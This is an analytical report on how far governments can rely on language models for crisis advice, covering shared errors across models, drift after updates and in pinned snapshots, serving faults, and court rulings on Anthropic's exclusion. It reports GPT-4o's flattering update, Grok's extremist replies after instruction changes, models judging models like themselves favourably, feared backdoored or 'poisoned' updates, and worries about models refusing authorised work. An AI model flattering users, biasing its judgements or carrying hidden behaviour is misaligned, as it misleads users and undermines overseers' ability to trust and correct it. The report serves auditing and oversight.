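*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set with more options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

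The 60 per cent figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas r concerns how often both are wrong. Both matter on a question with four options. If r is 0.5 and each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, then in 100 cases both are right in 85.5 and both are wrong in 5.5, giving the same wrong answer in about 3.3. An answer on which they agree is then wrong 3.7 per cent of the time, about nine times as often as it would be with independent models that choose at random among the wrong options when they are wrong.

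Buying from a different company did little to reduce agreement on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a pair of models added to this agreement. On the 71-model set, coming from the same company added about 2 points, while a typical increase in the accuracy of just one model added more than 5. On the larger set, coming from the same company added nearly 7 points. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller American company, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

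*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It starts from error consistency, a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will match on 82 per cent. If two models with that accuracy match on 91 per cent, their agreement is 9 points above 82, out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals r in the formula above.

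Goel and colleagues then refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They found that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable. This is a problem for a government, which will usually want the most capable model from each supplier.

Some of the similarity may come from wrong official answers in the exams. On those questions, two good models will both give the true answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike in their errors than they are. This seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

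A more serious problem for a defence ministry is that nobody can calculate r for crisis advice in the same way, because a ranked list of options has no answer key. The exam results show that models from different developers make some of the same mistakes of fact and reasoning, while the crisis experiments show that they weigh the use of force differently. Together, these results suggest that a second model is better at exposing one developer's leaning than at catching a factual mistake. It would help the analyst more with ranking sanctions and reinforcement than with estimating how long the two brigades can stay at the border.

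### Independently written software

Engineers faced this problem 40 years ago. To make critical systems more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write the same program and having the finished versions vote on each result. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. They had students at two American universities, working separately, write 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and ran each version on a million test cases.

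Each program was very reliable, and even the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson later traced many of these joint failures to difficult inputs that several programmers had handled wrongly, sometimes through quite different errors in the code.

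Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. A second version can still help, since most failures affected only one program. Mistakes probably overlap more among language models than among the students' programs. The students wrote their own code, while AI developers train their models on much of the same data.

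### Why models converge

Developers keep private the exact collections of text they use in the first stage of training, but they all draw heavily on the public web, books and published research. If most of what scholars have written about crises concerns one type of behaviour, every model will have been trained on a lot of text about it. Rivera and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that models may lean towards escalation because the study of international relations has focused more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down.

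Developers also train their models in similar ways. They generally use the same broad type of neural network, reward answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, and compare their results on many of the same public tests. A company that departs from its rivals' approach and scores worse has a reason to return to it.

Developers also increasingly use models to train other models. Human experts are slow and expensive, so a developer can have an existing model write training examples or grade a new model's answers. In tests by Goel and colleagues, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A developer that selects training answers by such marks would probably make its new model more like the judge. If two competing companies used the same judge, or trained their models on the same model's output, their products could become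 alike without either company copying the other.

Some convergence between models happens because they become more accurate. Two advisers that both know a missile's range will give the same figure, and no government should pay for a supplier that gets it wrong just to have variety.

### When the models agree

In one part of the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models whether a state such as Japan, South Korea or Ukraine should pursue nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer from every model was no. An official in Seoul would therefore learn almost nothing more from consulting all eight than from consulting one.

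The recommendation may well be right, but several governments have decided otherwise in the past. She cannot tell from the models' agreement whether they reached the same conclusion by weighing the evidence or learned the same reluctance in training. She would learn more by asking each model for the strongest opposing argument and having a human specialist judge it.

Models can also share leanings that depend on the country they are advising. In the 2025 benchmark, the models often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. To detect this, a British ministry would have to change the country's name in the question and see whether the advice changed, because comparing two of those models' answers about Britain would not reveal it.

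Adding more models to a vote does not solve the problem of shared errors either. Suppose questions vary in how hard they are for all models alike, each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. In one standard statistical model, the majority of three models is then wrong 8.8 per cent of the time, and adding more models never lowers that rate below about 7.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, the majority of three would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

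Kim and colleagues found a similar floor when they simulated employers using language models to screen job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews, but when each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Separate offices in a ministry could overlook the same option just as consistently, even if each picked its own supplier.

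### When the models disagree

If one model ranks sanctions first and another ranks reinforcement first, the analyst should start by running both again, because a single difference may be due to chance. In the nuclear benchmark, one model gave a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24 per cent of the crisis questions, and DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent.

If one model puts sanctions ahead of reinforcement in 70 per cent of runs and another does so in 50 per cent, a single run of each will produce different rankings half the time. That is not much more often than two runs of the first model, which will differ 42 per cent of the time. With 20 runs of each model, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 30 points. With 100 runs of each, it falls to about 13, which is small enough to be confident that the models differ. The extra runs cost little, and software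 can count the results.

If the difference holds up, she needs to find out what causes it. The models may have read a fact differently, for example whether the two brigades brought field hospitals, and she can check that in the reports. They may forecast the neighbour's response to sanctions differently, in which case she can ask what each forecast implies for the next few days and have the intelligence staff watch for it. Or they may agree on the facts and the forecasts but put different weight on reassuring the ally and avoiding a war. More data will not settle that, and the choice belongs to the minister. The paper will be most useful if it sets out both rankings and explains why they differ.

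Each model should answer before it sees the other's answer. If the second model receives the first one's list, its answer is partly a reaction to that list and not an independent opinion. For the same reason, the analyst should write down her own ranking before she reads either answer.

Research on model judges suggests that a third model, asked which adviser is right, may favour the one it most resembles. This is a reason not to let it decide. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as correct on 71 per cent of questions and a large Llama model on 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41. A third model can still be useful for listing the points on which two long answers conflict, as long as a person decides between them.

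Disagreement also lets officials choose the answer they already wanted. If one model recommends force in 20 per cent of runs on a given question and another does so in 40 per cent, an official who favours a strike and asks each model once has a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation of force. Even with only the more cautious model, he would have about a 67 per cent chance if he asked five times.

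If an official attaches only the answer he likes from several runs, the minister will read it as support from an independent adviser. A ministry can make this harder by fixing the question and the number of runs before anyone sees an answer, logging every run, and requiring papers to report the full count. The minister gets a very different picture from "force first in 1 run out of 5" than from that single run quoted alone.

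## Do updates change the advice, and does pinning prevent it?

A new version from the same developer can rank options differently from the old one, just as a rival's model can. Pinning helps the border analyst only if updates change the advice enough to matter and naming a snapshot keeps the advice from changing. There is fairly good evidence that updates change models' judgements, though hardly any of it concerns foreign policy. Naming a snapshot should keep the weights fixed, but it only partly stabilizes the answers she reads.

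### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, published the first widely read measurement of such changes. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent, and its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

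Both figures were misleading. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring treated the marks as errors. Once critics removed them, the drop disappeared. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was doing much arithmetic. The update had changed the model's default guess, but its skill was about the same.

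That should not reassure a ministry, because if an adviser's default guess about an ambiguous troop movement changes from "exercise" to "invasion", the advice has changed even if the model's ability has barely changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found the June version of GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the biggest changes were far larger than chance would produce, since a version asked the same question again gave a different answer only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time.

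Chishti and colleagues cite this case as a change that happened without a new version. But OpenAI sold the March and June models as separate dated snapshots, so a customer who had specified the March snapshot could have kept using it until OpenAI retired it.

### Leanings across successive versions

Later researchers looked at judgement as well as skill. Nogueira and colleagues put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out, and more hedging over time. Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found both slow drift and sudden changes, some of which matched no known update. Vasilyev (2026) reviews both studies in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.

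Aliases can hide larger changes. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias, a name that OpenAI can point to a different version of the model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gives the most detailed comparison of old models with their replacements. Models from several developers played a venture investor who reads a pitch for a language-learning start-up and decides whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, signalling gender, origin and whether the founder had attended an elite university such as Harvard or a lower-ranked one. Each model answered 5,400 times per run.

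Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs between September 2025 and October 2026. The preference survived each change of version, but its size and form changed, most clearly in DeepSeek. The old model funded elite founders slightly more often than others (by 7 points) and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them far more often (by 33 points) but gave them only about €9,000 more. The two DeepSeek runs were a year apart, so Facchini cannot separate the effect of the new version from other changes over that time.

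An acceptance test can fail in the same way. Suppose a ministry knows that its adviser tends to recommend reinforcement, and its test records how many troops the model proposes. If the successor proposes fewer troops but recommends sending them in many more crises, the test will show an improvement. A test needs to record the whole decision, including whether to act.

Updates leave some leanings largely unchanged. Facchini cites a study that found GPT-3.5's answers on 18 common biases in managers' decisions largely consistent between an early and a late version. The benchmarks by Jensen and colleagues can't show how much crisis advice drifts, because the 2025 and 2026 editions use different questions and test different models. A ministry that wants to know how much an update changes its adviser's advice on the use of force will have to put its own questions to both versions.

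### Thirty days of chatbots

Vasilyev's own experiment most closely matches the situation of an official using an assistant on a chat site. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups to score 40 actions of US presidents since Barack Obama from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Three of the set-ups were Claude models, and the other two were Gemini and Mistral. The set-ups also rated 15 hypothetical reforms.

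For four of the five chatbots, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another model did. A chatbot's scores for the same action moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, and some of that was ordinary run-to-run variation. Two different models asked on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

Those averages conceal three changes in the services themselves.

- On 27 September Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The chatbot's confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, its scores moved towards zero, and its comments grew to three or four times their previous length. On the screen, the main signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
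- On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data, where it usually gave January. On the same days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested and less consequential. Its scores for presidents' actions hardly changed.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 turned markedly neutral. At one setting, the share of actions it scored as having no material effect rose from 0.3 to 8 per cent. It went back to normal on the day of the release.

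Vasilyev could not establish what had happened to the two Claude models, and identified the unusual Opus days only after seeing the data. Still, the days before and after the release differed by a statistically significant amount on 11 of 12 measures. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 did not change during the period.

An official who consulted Opus 5 on 16 September and again on 23 September could have received a noticeably bolder assessment the second time, under the same model name. She could not pin a version on a chat site, but many programmers who can pin one don't. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) found in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* that 72 of 200 open-source systems built on language models did not pin a version.

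### GPT-4o, April 2025

Developers published explanations of four episodes in 2025, one at OpenAI, two at xAI and one at Anthropic. Outsiders could check only parts of these accounts.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 2 May, OpenAI attributed much of this to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

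Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. It had no release test for flattery. Users complained over the weekend, and late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days.

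A customer who had pinned a version would have been safe, because the fault lay in new weights and an application that named a dated GPT-4o snapshot kept calling the old ones. But pinning only delays the problem if the customer's acceptance test misses flattery, as OpenAI's did. A ministry could test for flattery by asking about each invented crisis twice, adding the second time that the minister favours a strike, and counting how often the ranking of options shifts toward a strike.

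### Grok, May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers posts on Musk's social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Users noticed at once, and the replies stopped the same day. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the bot's hidden instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish those instructions and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

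In July the failure was worse. Late on 7 July xAI updated the code that feeds the bot, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. On 12 July the company blamed outdated instructions that the update had restored, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. These made Grok echo the extremist posts it was replying to. The instructions were active for 16 hours, until xAI switched off the bot's replies. Six days after the shutdown, the Pentagon announced its award to xAI.

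xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying model, and its account of May likewise describes a change of instructions. If so, freezing the weights would have done nothing for anyone using the bot. An office with its own application, calling a Grok model through the programming interface, would probably have escaped both episodes, but only because it wrote its own hidden instructions.

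### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's three faults of August 2025 came from the way it ran its models, and Anthropic said it had not lowered quality on purpose. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected under one per cent of requests until a routine change on 29 August made it much more common. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a software error that sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

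Users reported problems through August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints until the number jumped at the end of the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic deployed fixes in the first half of September, so the longest-running fault lasted more than a month.

Pinning did not protect customers, because Claude Sonnet 4 already had a fixed version and the faults occurred without any change to its weights. A second host for the same model would have helped. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, while on Amazon's cloud it peaked at 0.18 per cent. The stray characters never reached Amazon's or Google's customers.

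Chishti and colleagues may have seen a small case of the same kind in their trial. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every check on one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. With so few runs, chance could also explain it.

### A pinned model that changed anyway

Every fault in the Claude episode was an accident that Anthropic later explained. In 2026 a researcher at Princeton found a pinned version behaving differently with no announcement.

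Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, aimed to separate a model's moral view from its reaction to the form of a question. If a model answers yes to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", its answers don't show its view. Huang asked ten models about 20 established moral dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying, each in many logically equivalent forms. These forms swapped "approve" for "oppose", reversed the order of the printed options and changed the labels. The models gave 1.35 million answers in total.

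The drift finding comes from a side investigation. Huang collected answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 and repeated a matched set of 768 trials seven weeks later, in August. The same software sent the questions both times, and the text it added around them differed only in dates and version stamps. Sonnet 4.6 has no date in its name, but Anthropic says in its documentation that the name refers to a fixed snapshot and promises not to update the model's weights or configuration. It also says that the routing, safety filters and sampling around the model can change and cause "minor differences".

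| What Huang measured in Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written when asked for "low" effort | 279 characters | None |
| Pull of the order in which options appeared (reasoning off) | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| Effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" (reasoning off) | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about a vet | Answered | Refused |

The order effect roughly halved. This estimate comes from only 11 groups of questions, but two larger comparisons also found falls of 41 to 48 per cent. The effect of the verb stayed the same to three decimal places, so a test that checked only the verb would have found no change in the model.

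Answers normally vary much less over such a period, at least for Claude. When Huang sent identical questions to two other Claude models two to four weeks apart, 97.5 per cent of one model's answers matched, as did 98.8 per cent of the other's. For a small OpenAI model, only 85.6 per cent matched, so each model needs its own baseline.

None of this shows that Sonnet 4.6 changed its moral views. Its sensitivity to the layout of a question, its willingness to answer and the amount of reasoning it did all changed, and these can still change its advice. Suppose the analyst's tool always prints reinforcement last of two options, and her model, otherwise evenly split, picks an option 18 percentage points more often when it comes last than when it comes first. The model then picks reinforcement in 59 per cent of runs. If an update halves that gap, the model picks it in 54.5 per cent. The model has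 become less biased, but the ministry's papers now favour the other option more often than before, without anyone having decided that they should.

### Why reasoning settings matter

A customer can request low, high or maximum reasoning effort, but the service determines how much reasoning happens. In Huang's main experiment, Sonnet 4.6 at low effort did no reasoning on 96.5 per cent of calls. Even with a budget of about 8,000, it typically used seven tokens.

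The amount of reasoning matters because it changes answers. With Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, the effect of the printed order fell from 0.13 to 0.02, while the effect of the word "yes" or "no" remained. So if a provider changes the rule that decides when a model reasons, the same weights can give different answers to the same request. At low effort, the model did some reasoning in 59 per cent of the repeated trials in June and in none in August.

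But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the order effect halved in trials where Huang had switched reasoning off. Something else in the serving layer must have changed, or Anthropic's description of its snapshots is incomplete. Huang could not identify the cause and found no notice from Anthropic about the change.

An office should log how many reasoning tokens each answer used, alongside the setting it requested. If it logs only the setting, it will see "low" in both June and August and miss the drop from 90 tokens to zero.

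### A dated snapshot a year later

Facchini's audit found something similar in an OpenAI model over a longer period. The 14 April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 judged the same start-up in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using byte-identical prompts.

Facchini measured each preference as the gap between two groups of founders divided by the typical spread of the amounts. The preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and the preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Chance alone would produce a difference between the two years at least as large as the one found across all nine preferences about once in 200 tests. When Facchini used the stricter method of treating the 36 founder names as the units of evidence, no single preference had clearly changed.

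To check for ordinary variation, Facchini ran the model again five weeks later. The result for the elite preference barely changed (0.38 against 0.37). On four of the nine preferences, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. On three others it was at most about twice as large, so those yearly changes may be noise.

In 2025 Facchini's software did not store the model name that OpenAI's interface returned, so the claim that the first answers came from this snapshot rests on the code that requested it. The outputs also don't show whether the serving layer changed or a different model was running behind the old name.

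A third case is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test of how strongly a model acting as judge steers another system's preferences. The same GPT-4o snapshot gave opposite results in May and June 2026, which the paper attributes to a silent update. But there were only eight runs each time, and all eight in June gave exactly zero, which could equally come from a fault in the test.

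### Checking which model an interface serves

The simplest check is whether the name the service returns with each answer matches the name requested. From 2026, Facchini logged both, and they matched in every call. But the provider supplies the returned name, so a match shows only that the provider claims to be running the requested version.

Requests for a model can be sent to a different one even when the name includes a version number. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and from 8 October routed requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but an office that had written "3.7" into its code and missed the documentation would have believed its adviser was pinned. In Facchini's test, the preference for elite founders was 0.41 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

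Auditors who have a copy of a model's weights can compare a service's answers with the answers that copy gives. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected answers from commercial services that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and from the weights Meta had published. They then used a statistical test to check whether both sets could come from the same model. Of 31 services, 11 gave a detectably different mix of answers. A host can cause this without meaning to deceive, for instance by storing the weights less precisely to cut running costs.

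A government cannot run that test on a closed model, because it has no reference copy. It can instead compare the adviser's answers with its past ones, which will show whether the service has changed but not whether it was the right model to begin with. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a version of this for systems in which one model marks another's work. The operator keeps a fixed set of questions with human marks, mixes them into the daily flow and has the judging model mark them again. If its marks on those questions change, the judge has changed, whether or not the work it marks has changed too.

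A ministry could ask its adviser about 20 invented crises, five times each, every night. Suppose the approved version ranks force first in 10 of the 100 answers on average, and the ministry sets an alarm to go off at 20 or more. If nothing changes, there will be a false alarm no more often than about once in 500 nights. If the true rate doubles to 20 per cent, the alarm has a 54 per cent chance of going off on any one night and about a 90 per cent chance of going off within three nights. A shift from 10 to 12 per cent would usually go unnoticed for months unless testers also added up the results over longer periods.

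Token counts offer another clue, since providers bill by them. Huang checked that the counts left no room for long hidden instructions around the questions. In three set-ups with a fixed reasoning budget, every request was 29 tokens longer than the same request with reasoning off. An office that saw a sudden jump in such a count would know that something had been added to its prompts, but not what the addition was.

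The contractor's application needs the same scrutiny, because an update to it can change the advice even if neither the model nor its provider changes. Huang captured what Anthropic's command-line tool, in its normal configuration, sends along with a user's question, and found almost 18,000 characters of instructions and descriptions of 30 tools.

### What a pin stops, reveals and misses

Pinning a snapshot keeps out new weights, which prevents both ordinary model updates and changes like the GPT-4o episode. It doesn't prevent changes around the weights, but it makes them easier to trace. If the nightly answers shift while the snapshot stays the same, the ministry can rule out a new model and check the filters, reasoning, routing and its own contractor's software.

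| Kind of change | Does naming a snapshot stop it? | How an office could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | Yes, until the snapshot retires | The version name in the log |
| Provider redirects a versioned name | No | Provider's notices, the returned name, repeated questions |
| New hidden instructions | Only if the office writes its own and the provider adds none | Token counts, repeated questions |
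| New filters or rules for reasoning | No | Counts of refusals and reasoning tokens |
| Faults in routing or hardware | No | Repeated questions, the same model at a second host |
| A leaning the model had when tested | No, the pin preserves it | New test questions, a second developer's model |

Repeated questions appear often in the last column, but they detect changes only on the topics they cover. Huang's two refusals turned up because two of the 20 dilemmas happened to involve a vet. If the analyst's nightly set includes border crises but no blockades, nobody will notice that a filter has started blocking questions about blockades until somebody needs an answer about one.

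## Can a developer alter a model the government has installed?

The pinned models that Huang and Facchini found behaving differently in 2026 ran on commercial services. On a classified network, someone other than the developer runs the copy that officials use. Whether the developer can still reach that copy became the main technical question in the dispute over Anthropic's exclusion. Two federal courts ruled on it within a month of each other. They reached opposite legal conclusions, although by then the two sides agreed on most of how the technology works.

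### The memo of 2 March

Emil Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo on 2 March 2026, one working day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. The memo is the only risk analysis behind the decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts.

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation if it felt that the department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Because the technology is opaque, he said, the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or back doors (concealed ways for an outsider to get in).

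The border analyst's tool might stop working halfway through the crisis. Its advice might shift between Monday and Thursday. Or its list of options might have been slanted since the ministry installed the model, in which case nothing would appear to change. A government would have to guard against each of these dangers differently.

Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while he assessed it. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering. He said his office took over these assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025 because it had the expertise. In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the department had broken its own rules. She also found nothing in the government's record explaining how Anthropic could technically disable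 or alter an installed Claude, or why tests before installation would miss a hidden bias.

### How a new Claude reaches a classified network

Anthropic replied mainly through a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads its public-sector business. Its chief science officer also submitted one. Lin's account of the process, given below, relies on Ramasamy's declaration.

| Stage | Who does the work | Anthropic's part |
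|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Anthropic | Makes every training choice |
| Delivery | Anthropic, to the department or a main defence contractor | Supplies the model |
| Security tests and evaluation | The cloud host and the department | Answers feedback and requests, but does not run or supervise the tests |
| Approval for use | The department | None |
| Daily use | The department and its contractors | Cannot see prompts, or change or shut down the model |
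| Replacement | All of the above, from the beginning | Trains the new model |

Ramasamy described an installed model as static, so it is the same after a million questions as on the first day. If he is right, Claude could not drift in Michael's sense, because Anthropic could add new data only by training a new model, which would have to go through the whole process again. The host or the contractor could still change the instructions or filters around the model.

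This account comes from an executive whose company stood to lose billions of dollars. It is still fairly strong evidence, because the department and its contractors run the systems he described and were well placed to show if he was wrong. They offered nothing to contradict him, and the government's lawyers relied on his description of the testing in their argument. The department had also started auditing its existing Anthropic software for tampering, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

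Ramasamy's declaration is better evidence of what Anthropic cannot do than of how well the department's tests work. Lin accepted that the department tests each model extensively on the kinds of task it plans to give it. But she treated those tests as able to find a planted weakness because the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. Nobody published the test questions, the pass marks or the number of models that failed.

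Claude's other approvals do not fill that gap. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work at the highest levels of cloud-security certification. That certification measures how well a system protects its data. A model could pass and still rank air strikes ahead of mediation more often than its predecessor.

### From shutting off the model to tampering with the next one

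The government soon dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he left out that claim and discussed only the risk from updates to the model. By the time the two sides argued for a final judgment, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's [Department of War's] true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might supply a new version it had secretly trained to behave in ways the department did not want.

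Lin took these changes as a sign that the department had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. A more charitable reading is that officials learned how the installation worked and kept the part of their argument that still held. That part is the stronger one, because the developer makes every training choice for the next version and the buyer can't inspect the result as it would ordinary software. An engineer with access to a program's source code can find the line that sends data to a stranger, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights and list everything it will do.

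The developer can therefore influence the advice only through updates, which the government can refuse. Once the department approves a version, Anthropic has no further control over those weights, and its later training does not affect officials until the department approves another version.

The government's lawyers later said they feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation simply by signing the department's terms. If so, signing those terms doesn't remove the risk with OpenAI, Google or xAI either, since they also train their models out of the government's sight. The government answered that it trusted those companies and had stopped trusting Anthropic.

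It is hard to judge how much officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Lin thought all of this was inconsistent with a real belief that the company might poison its software. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the continued dealings did not persuade the appeals judges in Washington because they regarded the government's work with Anthropic as limited.

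### Two rulings on the same technology

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Both also ruled on free speech and due process, where Lin sided with Anthropic and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it.

The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She read that as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused two uses in a negotiation. She also found no risk specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. She saw no emergency over future versions, because the department decides when to install them.

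Lin found that the government had given no concrete reason to expect a poisoned update from Anthropic, though she did not find that one was impossible. She also found that the department could remove Claude by ordinary means, with the company's help, if it had lost confidence.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

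Katsas wrote the majority opinion. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority defined "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad intent. Under that definition, it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could, in theory, supply updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority concluded Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after installation.

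The majority also gave the secretary more room to judge than Lin did. Katsas found that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas required only that the fear be reasonable, whereas Lin had asked for evidence that Anthropic would do such a thing.

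Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Since the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, this makes more sense as a worry that Claude will refuse a task because of its training than as a worry that Anthropic will shut the model down. A trained refusal is already in the weights when the department installs them, so it isn't an alteration, and the department's testers have a chance to find it.

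The majority's reading of the statute could cover many companies. If training a model counts as arranging or controlling it, every developer that sells one to the government fits the definition. Anthropic argues in its petition that the law now presumptively covers "every government contractor". Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would also be a supply-chain risk. A defender of the ruling could answer that the secretary must still judge the risk serious enough to act on, and that he did not designate the other AI companies, which have the same technical powers.

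Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the government cannot exclude a company under this law for "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own limits. The quotation appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which seems to be an Argentine site's copy of an American news story. Her distinction also matters to buyers, because a ministry that knows about a restriction can arrange for another model to do the restricted work.

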